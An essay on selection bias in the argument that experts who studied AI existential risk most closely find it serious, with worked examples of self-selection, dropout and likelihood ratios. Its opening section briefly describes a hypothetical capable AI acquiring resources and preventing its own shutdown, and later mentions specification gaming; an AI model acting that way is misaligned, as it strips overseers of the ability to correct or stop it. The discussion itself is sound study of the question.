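# Selection bias in the argument that those who studied AI risk most closely found it serious

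## The argument from close study and the objection to it

The argument from close study is that the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are probably serious, because the people who have examined them most closely tend to think so. The usual objection is that people choose whether to examine the question, and someone who already suspects that AI is dangerous is more likely to spend months reading about it than someone who finds the idea silly. Someone who raises this objection can accept that these people are worried while disputing what their worry is evidence of.

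The danger is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Arguments that AI could cause one usually begin with the claim that developers may build systems more capable than people at most tasks without knowing how to give them the intended goals. A capable system with some other goal would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, since both help with almost any goal (researchers call this instrumental convergence), and humans might then lose control permanently. A person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe is informally called p(doom), and estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

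### The premises

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People who have studied AI risk closely tend to find it serious.
2. Close study of a question tends to improve a person's judgment of it.
3. So the view of the people who have studied AI risk closely is evidence that the risk is serious.

Versions of this argument are common. *Experts are highly concerned*, a page on the introductory website AISafety.info, is written for readers who wonder whether experts have looked into the technicalities and found the concerns legitimate. Its answer is yes, and it lists laboratory heads, prizewinning academics and AI safety specialists who are concerned. It also names two prominent dissenters, LeCun and Andrew Ng. The investor Paul Graham made the point more briefly in a remark that started the online discussion *Is this true?*, saying that people with a good understanding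 of AI worry more than people with a poor one.

"Close study" here means study of the risk question itself, that is, of the arguments about where AI systems might lead. Graham's version is slightly different because it appeals to knowledge of how to build those systems. In Field's survey of AI experts, the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, which fits the first premise. But the most concerned were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, which fits poorly with Graham's version.

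The second premise is common sense for most subjects. It is strongest when people who study a question find out whether they were right, as a weather forecaster does the next day. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on human extinction. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, wrote that he used to be highly skeptical of attempts to predict things mainly by logic and reflection, without such feedback. He has since moderated that view, though he still thinks feedback is very valuable. The premise can still hold without it, because careful reading also improves judgment by exposing bad inferences and unnoticed assumptions. But the premise is weaker for AI risk than for the weather, and it is hard to say how much weaker.

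### Why the opinions of a few people carry so much weight

A layperson who wants to know whether a danger is real would normally ask the relevant profession. The obvious one here is AI research, and many AI researchers are not very worried. If they had examined the arguments and rejected them, that would be strong evidence against the risk, and the opinions of a small group of specialists would matter little by comparison.

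Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), for some years took the silence of AI experts to mean that they had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to engage. He later changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that no mainstream field, academic or otherwise, could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on potential risks from advanced AI, because the subject mixed technical and social questions, bore on no recognisable near-term problem, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. In a longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the relevant issues than Nick Bostrom or certain staff at MIRI. Bostrom is the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a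 2014 book on the dangers of very capable AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that had been making similar arguments for years, mostly to little effect.

If Karnofsky was right, the typical AI researcher's lack of concern in 2016 was weak evidence that the risk was small, because even a skilled researcher could not judge the risk well without studying it. In *AI Timelines*, a later essay about when very powerful AI might arrive, Karnofsky similarly complained that AI researchers did not seem to be thinking very hard about that question. He compared asking them to forecast it to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they have some of the relevant knowledge but forecasting is a different job.

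The same observation also supports the sceptics. The AI researcher Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, doubts that most people who answer surveys about AI risk are "performing a careful risk analysis". That is a reason to discount ordinary researchers' worried answers as well as their unworried ones. This leaves the few people who did examine the question, so it matters a great deal how they came to do so.

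MIRI exists because its founders thought advanced AI was very important, and a person who disagrees has little reason to apply for a job there. The pool of researchers has grown since 2016, but partly with money from people who had already decided that the subject was important. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, very few sceptical experts have gone through the classic arguments and written out, point by point, where they disagree. Garfinkel, a researcher who did go through them, concluded that most rely on fuzzy, abstract concepts and toy thought experiments. The first premise therefore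 describes a tendency with exceptions. The exceptions may be scarce because few people can study the arguments and remain unconvinced, or because few unconvinced people take the trouble to study them.

### Selection bias

The second reading is the objection from selection bias, the error that arises when the people observed differ from everyone else in a way connected with the thing being measured. The epidemiology paper *Use of genetic correlations to examine selection bias* describes it as the difference between the estimate from the analysed sample and the true value in the target population. Here the sample is the people who chose to study AI risk, and the thing measured is how worried a person is after studying it.

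Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known example from medicine. Several observational studies found less coronary heart disease among women who took it than among women who did not. Later trials, which assigned the treatment at random, suggested that it might raise the risk. *Selection bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, explains that the women who had chosen the therapy were already more health-conscious, more physically active and of higher socioeconomic status. They would probably have had healthier hearts without it.

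An observer can also introduce the bias without noticing, through the people they happen to know. In the discussion of Graham's remark, one commenter said that the AI workers they knew were far less optimistic than people outside the field. Another asked where the commenter had met each group. If the AI workers came from LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a staple subject, and the others were relatives, the difference might reflect how the commenter knew them as much as anything the AI workers had learned. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the stricter meaning of selection bias in research on causes, where the supposed cause and the supposed effect both influence whether a person ends up in the sample. This example fits that meaning because working in AI and worrying about AI each make a person more likely to be someone a LessWrong reader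 knows.

Two probabilities make the objection precise. The first is P(concerned | studied), where the vertical bar means "given that". It is the share of concerned people among those who have studied the question. The second is P(concerned | made to study), the share who would be concerned if people were made to study the question regardless of their interest or opinion. Anyone can estimate the first by asking people who have studied, but the second describes a situation that mostly has not happened. The average learning effect, which is the change in belief that study causes, is the difference between P(concerned | made to study) and the share of people who were concerned before anybody studied.

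P(concerned | studied) can be far higher than P(concerned | made to study), even if study changes nobody's mind. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 already think AI risk is serious. If half of them study the question, and 2% of the other 900 do, the people who study it will include 50 who are concerned and 18 who are not. P(concerned | studied) is then 50 out of 68, or 74%, while P(concerned | made to study) is still the original 10%.

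Now suppose instead that study convinces one in three of the unworried and leaves the worried as they were. Among the volunteers, 6 of the 18 doubters become concerned, which brings the concerned share to 56 out of 68, or 82%. If all 1,000 people had studied, 300 doubters would have become concerned and the share would be 40%. The learning effect has risen from zero to 30 percentage points, but the concerned share among the volunteers has risen only from 74% to 82%. An observer with a small sample of volunteers and no way of knowing the take-up rates could not tell a powerful learning effect from none.

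The objection applies to sceptics as well. People who think AI is likely to end in disaster have a reason to avoid careers building it, so selection also partly explains the calm of those who do build it.

### Three explanations of the pattern

At least three things could explain why people who study AI risk closely are more worried than others. Studying the arguments may show people good reasons to worry. Study may also persuade people without giving them good reasons. Or people who are already worried may choose to study the subject. All three can be true at once, even of the same person.

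People can be persuaded without good reasons even when nobody is dishonest. In the blog essay *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes how this could happen. A prominent thinker guesses that some risk is 5%. Others who have no firm basis for their own number settle near that guess, and newcomers then mistake the agreement of many clever people for a finding. titotal also suggests that safety researchers have a motive to believe they are saving humanity and not just fixing software. The essay does not measure how much either psychological effect changes real estimates, but estimates in this area do influence one another. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, has put his own figure above 50% and then lowered it to between 10 and 20% because others disagree. Adjusting for other people's views may be sensible modesty, but it also means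 that ten worried experts provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

Prior worry is only one of the reasons people begin studying AI risk. A computer science student whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed had for a while rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking more about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with, among other things, how much the welfare of future people counts, convinced him to work on it. He is a counterexample to the simplest form of the objection, since he doubted the arguments when he first met them. He is also a poor example of the argument from close study, because he was moved by a view about the value of future lives, which has no bearing on how probable a catastrophe is.

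Suppose that someone ruled out self-selection by picking people at random and having them study AI risk for months, and that many more of them were worried at the end than at the start. That would establish a learning effect but leave open whether they had learned something true. Jurors do not volunteer for a particular trial, yet a jury that heard only the prosecution would convict more often than one that heard both sides, whether or not the defendants were guilty. Inferring that the concern is warranted from the fact that study causes it requires the second premise, that study improves judgment, and random assignment does not support that premise.

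The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the same 1,000 people, we can assume that study convinces one in three doubters if the risk is serious and none if it is not. A randomly chosen volunteer then has an 82% chance of being worried if the risk is serious and a 74% chance if it is not, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who had put the chance of serious risk at 10% should move to about 11% on meeting a worried volunteer. A worried person who had been made to study would be much stronger evidence. The probabilities would be 40% and 10%, so the ratio would be 4 and the same 10% would rise to 31%. But if the literature is persuasive enough to convince one in three doubters even when the risk is small, both probabilities for people made to study are 40%, the ratio is 1, and the estimate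 stays at 10% even though there was no self-selection.

In these examples, the objection can at most reduce the ratio to 1. The worry of people who studied the risk closely would then not count as evidence, and a person's estimate of the risk would stay where their other evidence had put it, at 10% or 60%. Lowering the estimate would require evidence that is more probable if the risk is small, such as a flaw in the arguments themselves.

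## How prior belief decides who takes up the question

The simplest form of selection is self-selection, in which people decide whether to study AI risk, often based on what they already believe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million has little reason to read a long book about it.

Prior belief affects later choices too. A worried reader is more likely than an unworried one to apply for a job in AI safety. People who find the whole idea far-fetched rarely work out a probability of human extinction and publish it, so published estimates come disproportionately from people who took the danger seriously to begin with. (Doubters who do start reading may also stop early, a separate process that Philip Trammell has modelled.)

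*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a similar effect in forecasts of when AI will reach human level. It argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts should give earlier dates than "random people who became well informed" would. In a dataset of forecasts from MIRI, the median forecast from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI) was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers.

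AI Impacts concedes that expertise might explain the gap, since the specialists may know more. It treats the gap as a probable upper limit on the size of the bias. But that limit would fail if learning about AGI made people expect slower progress, because the bias would then have to be larger than the gap to produce it.

This selection can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. *The paradox of expert opinion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it would occur even if all experts were perfectly rational and began with the same assumptions. Those who happened to meet stronger evidence for a field's premises early on would have more reason to enter it. One commenter objected that, under Aumann's agreement theorem, perfectly rational people who know each other to be rational should end up agreeing. The post's author replied that they would have to share every belief faster than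 new evidence came in, which real researchers don't do.

Another commenter objected to the post's string theory example because physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence is available. That is a fair point about physics, but it makes the problem look worse for AI risk, where decisive evidence may not arrive in time to be useful. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suspect in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the opinions people held when they joined the community.

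### The arithmetic of entry

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people are already concerned about AI risk, and that 20% of them go on to study it, compared with 1% of the other 900. Of the 29 people who study it, 20 are concerned, or 69%. Of the 971 who don't, 80 are concerned, or about 8%. An observer who compared the two groups might well attribute the difference to what people learned from studying the question, even though nobody in this example has learned anything.

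The general formula uses three quantities. Let *p* be the share of people who are concerned before anyone studies, *a* the fraction of concerned people who take up the study, and *b* the fraction of everyone else who does. If nobody changes their mind, then

concerned share among students = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Only the ratio of the two entry rates matters. Rates of 2% and 0.1% would also give 69%, with a tenth as many students. This is easiest to see in odds, the number of concerned people divided by the number of unconcerned ones. The odds among students are the original odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the example, the original odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 20, so they become 20 to 9.

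| Entry rate of the concerned, as a multiple of everyone else's | Concerned share among students if 10% were concerned at the start | If 30% were concerned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 46% |
| 5 | 36% | 68% |
| 10 | 53% | 81% |
| 20 | 69% | 90% |
| 50 | 85% | 96% |

Several mild preferences can multiply to a ratio of 20 or more. If concerned people are three times as likely as others to start reading, to take a job after reading, and to publish an estimate once they have the job, the combined ratio is 27. If 10% of people were concerned at the start, 75% of those publishing estimates would be concerned.

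The formula also shows the limits of what selection can explain. If 95% of the people who studied the question were concerned, and only 10% of people had been concerned at the start, selection alone could explain the difference only if concerned people were 171 times as likely as others to take up the question. Anyone who finds that ratio implausible would need another cause, such as a learning effect.

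Nobody seems to have measured these entry rates for AI risk, so the numbers above are illustrative. The philosophy of religion is better documented. A 2014 survey by Bourget and Chalmers covered 931 philosophers, 47 of whom specialised in religion. About 72% of the specialists were theists, compared with about 12% of the others. That means roughly 34 of the 137 theists (25%) had chosen the specialism, compared with 13 of the 794 non-theists (1.6%). If nobody had changed their mind about God, theists would have been about 15 times as likely to enter the field.

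Some of them may have changed their minds. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed since. Of the 139 whose answers she analysed, 61% were theists, and 44% gave their religious identity or upbringing as a reason for specialising. Seventeen had lost their religious belief, often as undergraduates who encountered philosophical objections to theism, and 13 had become religious. Most of the theists were religious already, so conversion does not explain the theist majority in her sample.

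De Cruz relied on people's own accounts of their motives, and could not survey anyone who had lost their faith and left the field. The parallel with AI is also loose, because hardly anyone grows up believing in AI catastrophe the way many people grow up in a religion. The entry ratio for AI risk might therefore be much lower than 15. Still, the example of the philosophers shows that a ratio of that size can occur among people whose job is to make arguments.

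### What selection does to the evidence

Consider someone who knows only that most students of AI risk are concerned, and who wants to know whether the arguments for the risk are sound. Suppose that a concerned majority has a probability of 0.9 if the arguments are sound and 0.1 if they are not. The likelihood ratio is then 9. A person who had given the arguments a 20% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 9 to 4, which is 69%. (That this is also the concerned share in the entry example is a coincidence.)

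Now suppose concerned people are so much more likely to take up the question that a concerned majority would often appear anyway, raising the second probability from 0.1 to, say, 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the same person should move from 20% to only 27%.

These inputs are illustrative too, and the result is very sensitive to the second probability, which is the chance that most people who study AI risk would be concerned even if the arguments were bad. Someone who can't tell whether it is 0.1 or 0.6, and who thinks the two equally likely, should use the average, 0.35. The ratio is then about 2.6, and the 20% rises to 39%. Much of the disagreement about the argument from close study is over this probability.

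One way to reduce selection is to ask a broader group. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours does this for the date at which AGI might arrive. The review begins with the heads of AI companies, who are "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and want to raise money, and then turns to a survey of thousands of AI researchers. The drawback of applying this method to AI risk is that the broader group is less selected partly because fewer of its members have studied the question, and study was supposed to make their opinions valuable.

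80,000 Hours still gives some weight to the company leaders' views. They know more than outsiders about the next generation of systems, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. People who have studied AI risk and are concerned about it might deserve similar treatment, but they have no comparable record of accuracy on extinction from which to judge how much to discount their views.

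### Selection in the comparison groups

Selection also affects the groups that people who study AI risk are compared with. In July 2023, participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, argued about a 2022 forecasting tournament. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI.) In the tournament, AI experts had given much higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy on short-range questions. One participant suggested that only people who already saw a substantial risk would become safety researchers. Another replied that this "cuts both ways", because forecasters who saw such a risk might already have left forecasting to work on it.

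If 20 of 100 forecasters are concerned about AI risk and half of those 20 leave for safety work, 10 of the remaining 90 are concerned. The share has fallen from 20% to 11% without anyone finding a flaw in the arguments. The share of worried engineers in ordinary AI development would fall in the same way if some of them left.

The size of this effect depends on the size of the comparison group. In the example with 1,000 people, entry raised the concerned share among those who took up the question from 10% to 69% but lowered it among everyone else only from 10% to 8%. AI Impacts makes the same point about timelines and expects most of the bias to be in the smaller, selected group. The departure of a few dozen people could noticeably change the makeup of a small circle of elite forecasters, but hardly that of the tens of thousands of people who do AI research.

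It is also unclear whether selection raises or lowers concern about AI risk in these groups. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and that a high p(doom) may make people more likely to take up forecasting, which would make forecasters more worried than average to begin with. They make a similar argument about AI researchers, many of whom entered the field because they believed AI could change the world. Someone who believes that can reasonably think the change might be terrible. But people who expect a catastrophe also have a reason to stay out of the field, as noted above.

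According to a comment in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance doesn't prove that the experts were worried before they studied AI risk, since a person may go to a meetup after being convinced by a book. But the gap suggests that the two groups differed from the start, which is a reason not to attribute the experts' higher estimates entirely to their expertise.

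Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, mainly because they think people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their estimates. That may be a sensible rule for deciding who has to make the case for a policy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large the risk is. For that person, a bias towards low estimates matters as much as a bias towards high ones.

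The reply about comparison groups therefore weakens the sceptics' evidence more than it strengthens the argument from close study. If worried people have left forecasting or engineering, the lack of concern among those who remain is weaker evidence that the risk is small. But the proportion of people studying AI risk who are concerned is still just as inflated.

### Money and careers

Self-selection affects who enters the field, and a related charge is that the field rewards people for being worried once they are in it. A participant in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* wrote that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers. Another was baffled by this, because safety research would not rank among the top thousand strategies for becoming rich and famous. The reply was that a safety researcher's job security and status still depend on the risk being high.

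Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different decisions. Low pay is a good reply to the suggestion that people enter AI safety for the money, but a weaker one to the suggestion that people with careers in the field would lose a lot by changing their minds. Even so, many safety researchers have technical skills that other employers want, so few would be ruined if they stopped believing in the cause.

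Low pay also makes self-selection worse. A badly paid job is taken mostly by people who believe in its purpose, while better pay attracts people who are indifferent to it. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose that better salaries raised the entry rate of the unconcerned from 1% to 5% and left the rate for the concerned at 20%. Then 45 unconcerned students would enter alongside the 20 concerned ones, and the concerned share would fall from 69% to 31%. If safety researchers are defended on the grounds that they could earn more elsewhere, that is also a reason to think they were worried before they entered the field.

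Funding has grown since the early days, as Open Philanthropy's spending after 2016 shows. But MIRI's staff were making these arguments years earlier, so that money cannot be what first convinced them. Its influence on people who joined later is harder to judge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". If most grantmakers are concerned about AI risk, an applicant who has come to doubt it may reasonably wonder whether to say so.

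People who build AI also have incentives. A participant in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out that developers gain both profit and status if the public sees them as creators of a fantastic technology rather than a source of existential risk. The leading AI companies can also pay far more than most non-profits. If only the size of the reward mattered, the pressure to find the risk small would probably be stronger. But a developer's incentives are mixed, because warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power. A safety researcher at an AI company is under both pressures, since the company profits from AI while the researcher's job exists because of the risk.

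The same participant objected that explanations from incentives are too "easy to vary", because the argument works the same way if one reverses the direction of the bias or replaces AI with nuclear war or climate change. This is a strong objection to using incentives as a complete explanation. Climate scientists' jobs also depend on public interest in the climate, and that tells us very little about how much the planet is warming. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of how far incentives had moved anyone's estimate. Without one, incentives are a reason to give somewhat less weight to the opinions of both safety researchers and developers, but they do not show which group is closer to the truth.

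### A panel that discloses its selection

AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* is unusually candid about how its interviewees were selected. The interviewers contacted researchers they knew or knew of at AI laboratories, safety organisations and universities. All the interviewees were concerned about AI risk and spent at least part of their working time trying to reduce it. AI Impacts says that the selection was not systematic, that it expects "some substantive bias", and that the interviewees have an incentive to interpret the evidence as stronger than it is. It advises readers to treat the interviews as evidence for AI risk claims, not as an unbiased review of the evidence overall.

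In the formula, the unconcerned had an entry rate of zero, so the concerned share had to be 100% whether or not the arguments are good. The interviewees' unanimous concern therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

The interviewers spent most of the time asking what evidence each researcher found most convincing, and followed up on particular problems such as specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal terms of its task while defeating the purpose. A reader can look up the reported cases and judge whether they are real and how much they matter. The fact that a worried person chose a case does not make it less real. The interviewers also asked each researcher for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but a reader has no comparable way to check those answers.

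## How doubters leave before the later arguments

Selective dropout happens after self-selection, among people who have already opened a book about AI risk. Someone who finds the first chapter weak will probably not read the rest, so the people who reach the last chapter are mostly those who found the earlier ones convincing. This could leave a large majority of believers among the best-read even if everyone had been neutral at the start.

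The economist Philip Trammell described the process in an essay called "But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?", a question that believers in an unusual claim often ask about the people who reject it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) recommended the essay in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, where he explained his unease about estimates of that risk as high as 80% by 2070. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted its central passage on LessWrong that September, in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, and several readers replied.

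### Trammell's model

Trammell imagines a person who comes across a claim that few people believe, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money and talent. The person hears a first round of arguments. Their apparent strength is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero. If the arguments don't seem compelling enough, the person drops out. Otherwise, the person explains their remaining objections to whoever is making the case and hears a second round of arguments in reply. The process then repeats.

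Because of the random error, two equally fair and intelligent people can react differently to the same argument. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and an argument's true strength is half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the errors spread) above the level at which people keep going. About 70% of listeners will keep going, compared with about 30% if its true strength is half a standard deviation below that level. If the errors were a quarter as large, luck would hardly matter, and the figures would be 98% and 2%.

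The errors are probably small for a mathematical proof and large for an argument about the future of AI. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment from an effective altruism forum, raises the related concern that people in the movement don't appreciate how qualitative their arguments are, or how dangerous that is when combined with selection effects. The commenter lists instrumental convergence and the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal among these arguments.

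### Five arguments and a thousand listeners

Suppose that a conclusion depends on all five of the arguments for it, that each argument convinces 70% of the people who hear it, and that accepting one makes a person no more likely to accept the next. A thousand people hear the first argument, and anyone who rejects an argument stops there.

| Argument | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who stop there | Final believers, as a share of those who hear it |
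|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 17% |
| Second | 700 | 490 | 210 | 24% |
| Third | 490 | 343 | 147 | 34% |
| Fourth | 343 | 240 | 103 | 49% |
| Fifth | 240 | 168 | 72 | 70% |

Of the 240 people who hear the fifth argument, 168 accept it, so 70% of those who studied the case most closely believe the conclusion. If all 1,000 had heard every argument, the same 168 people would have believed it, or 17%. Dropout leaves the number of believers unchanged but removes 760 doubters from the group that an observer would call well informed.

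In the last column, belief rises steadily with the amount of study, which looks very much like a learning effect. Part of the example is a real learning effect, since hearing all the arguments would convince 17% of people if nobody believed the conclusion at the start. But an observer who looked only at the people who had studied the most would put the effect at 70 percentage points.

That observer would also misread the agreement among the 240 people who studied the arguments most deeply. They all accept the first four arguments, but only because everyone who rejected one of them has left. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that those four arguments are good, and only their reaction to the fifth is informative.

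Of the 700 people who heard the second argument, 490 think a doubter who stopped there is wrong about it, including all 240 who reached the fifth. Most of the other doubters also have an objection that most people who know the argument reject. Yet 83% of people would reject at least one of the five arguments. The effect is stronger in a longer case. If there were twenty arguments and each convinced 90% of listeners, 90% of people would disagree with any particular doubter's objection, but only 12% would accept all twenty. This is why Trammell thinks believers can feel extremely secure whether or not they are right.

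The people who accept all five arguments may still be right. If listeners judge independently and are right more often than not, 490 acceptances out of 700 are excellent evidence for the second argument. Five arguments with that kind of support would make a good case for the conclusion, even though only 17% of people would accept all of them. On a more cautious reading, a reasonable person should give each argument a 70% chance of being right, and therefore give the conclusion a 17% chance. That would be a reason to reject most conclusions, but a 17% chance of existential catastrophe is well within what people usually call serious.

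The amount of bias also depends on how much the conclusion requires. The claim in Trammell's philanthropy example is demanding because it requires that AI is dangerous, that money can reduce the danger, and that no other use of the money is better. A more modest claim, such as that governments should pay some attention to the risk, might need only the first two arguments in the table. In that case, 70% of the people who heard both would believe it, compared with 49% if everyone had heard both.

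If any one argument were enough, the bias would be in the opposite direction. People who worry about AI often say that a catastrophe could happen in many different ways, so refuting one scenario doesn't refute the others. If the five arguments described separate routes to disaster and each still convinced 70% of people, almost everyone who heard all five would accept at least one. Many of the 300 people who left after the first would then have been convinced if they had stayed. The same is true if a later argument answers the objection that made someone leave, as the later rounds in Trammell's model are meant to do. In these cases it is fair to complain that the people who left haven't engaged with the later arguments, but the complaint is a poor one if the conclusion depends on the first argument and nothing later repairs it.

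### How far one reaction predicts the next

The 17% figure also assumes, unrealistically, that a person's reactions to different arguments are unrelated. At the opposite extreme, the same 700 people accept every argument and the other 300 reject every one. The 300 leave at once, and everyone who hears the fifth argument believes the conclusion. If all 1,000 had heard every argument, 70% would have believed it. The people who stayed still overstate the level of agreement, but a large majority would be convinced either way.

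The table below compares these two cases with two others.

| How people react | Convinced by any one argument | People who hear the fifth | Believers among them | Believers if everyone heard all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reaction is independent | 70% | 240 | 70% | 17% |
| Half accept each argument with a 90% chance, half with a 50% chance | 70% | 359 | 87% | 31% |
| The same 700 people accept everything | 70% | 700 | 100% | 70% |
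| 100 people accept everything, and the rest accept each argument with a 20% chance | 28% | 101 | 99% | 10% |

The bottom row should worry believers most. Each argument fails to convince 72% of a general audience, but the people who have studied the most agree almost unanimously, because nearly everyone left by the fifth argument is one of the 100 people who accept everything.

A simple rule connects the last two columns. The believers' share among those who studied most deeply is too high by a factor of 1,000 divided by the number of people who hear the fifth argument. This factor is about 4.2 in the independent case and about 1.4 in the case with the same 700 people. If the people who left would have stayed unconvinced, correcting for dropout would therefore require only the fraction of starters who reached the end. That fraction is hard to find for AI risk, since someone who abandons a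 book after thirty pages rarely tells anyone.

A person's reactions to the five arguments could be correlated for several reasons, including trust in the speaker. Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *Can arguments change minds?*, writes that much empirical evidence suggests arguments are not very efficient at changing minds. She thinks explaining this requires looking at the context of the arguments as well as their quality, including how messages spread through networks of attention. Trammell's listeners respond to the argument in front of them, with some error. If real listeners respond partly to the speaker, someone who likes the speaker will tend to accept all five arguments, and someone who doesn't may leave early regardless of how good the arguments are.

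Differences in ability might also explain why so few people accept every argument. Noosphere89 points out that if a few people are much better than everyone else at a subject, it becomes very hard to tell whether a small group is right or has been fooled by selection. The 100 people who accept everything might be the most credulous or the most perceptive. According to a passage in the repost, exceptional ability matters most in areas like theoretical physics, where Einstein could reach general relativity before overwhelming data would have led others to it. It matters less in machine learning, which depends more on experiments and engineering. That makes it somewhat less plausible that only a few people are clever enough to see the danger of AI. But the passage is about building AI systems, and judging arguments about extinction may require a different skill.

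### Weak first arguments and tired readers

Dropout also reduces the number of people in a position to criticise the later arguments. The LessWrong user 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes in a comment, concluded that a movement with a bad argument at an early stage will face fewer objections to the arguments that come after it. In the first example, 532 people hear one of the last four arguments and reject it. If the first argument convinced only 20% of people instead of 70%, that number would fall to 152. The later arguments would have less than a third as many critics without being any better, and 70% of the people who reached the fifth would still believe the conclusion.

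1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an obviously dubious story puts off everyone except the people gullible enough to send money. An abrasive leader can have the same effect. Fewer people bother to read the leader's work, and the leader can then boast that nobody has refuted it. 1a3orn doesn't think anyone has to plan this, since belief systems structured this way may survive better than others.

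The drawback of the protection is that, in the example, 800 people would know what they disliked about the first argument, and some would say so in public. People who want to persuade a wide audience have good reason to replace an argument that loses four fifths of that audience.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, questioned whether people hear arguments one at a time and stop at the one they dislike. They may instead sample the whole case at different rates and get fed up with all of it. Steiner thinks the difference isn't very important. That seems right for the number of believers, because doubtful people leave sooner than convinced ones either way. The difference matters more for the later debate, because someone who is tired of the whole case may have no particular objection that a believer could answer.

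People also leave for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as a new job or a new baby, and these departures cause no bias. If they were the only departures, the people who finished would be a random sample of those who started, and 17% of them would believe the conclusion in the first example.

### Judging the critics' objections

Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, felt that this discussion focused too much on whom to defer to. Readers can also look at what the critics say. Arnold writes that for a while he held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and he could imagine clever arguments convincing him of something false. He changed his mind over four years, partly because he read the critics' replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson. It seemed to him that the critics didn't understand the main points or even address them.

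Reading the objections is a better way to judge the case for AI risk than counting the people who make them. But if Trammell is right, poor criticism is likely even when the case is bad, because many people who could have written good criticism will have left early. A critic who stopped at the first argument will seem to have missed the other four. Noosphere89 made a similar reply, agreeing that bad objections are some evidence for the arguments but saying the selection is so strong that this evidence is very limited.

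Arnold says he has more recently seen critics who address most of the real points. None has persuaded him that AI is not extremely risky, though he thinks some of their ideas might change what people should do about it. This is better evidence than the four years of bad replies, because strong critics would be more likely to find a serious flaw if one existed. But it is still the judgment of one reader who had come to find the case convincing.

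### When agreement becomes the test of understanding

It can be hard to tell whether a critic has understood an argument. If a critic says that chatbots already understand what people want, a believer might answer that the critic has misunderstood, because the argument was always about whether a far more capable system would care what people want. The believer may well be right, since people do misread these arguments. But if the believer says this to every critic who is still unconvinced after the explanation, only believers can count as having engaged with the arguments, and "everyone who has engaged with the arguments is worried" is true by definition. A Sikh could defend Sikhism in the same way. The statement about AI risk then has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would be just as true if the risk were negligible.

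A group can also reason in a less obvious circle if it chooses its experts because it agrees with them and then cites their views as expert opinion, since it is then partly citing itself. The list in *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* includes claims that certain people should be doing research on the long-term future because they have published other arguments "that we agree with". Sceptics do something similar when they say that nobody who really understands language models could be worried about them.

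People also tend to expect more study from doubters than from those who are worried. Worried people seldom ask a newcomer who was alarmed by one introductory article to show that they have engaged with the counterarguments, but they may give a reading list to a newcomer who was unconcerned after reading the same article.

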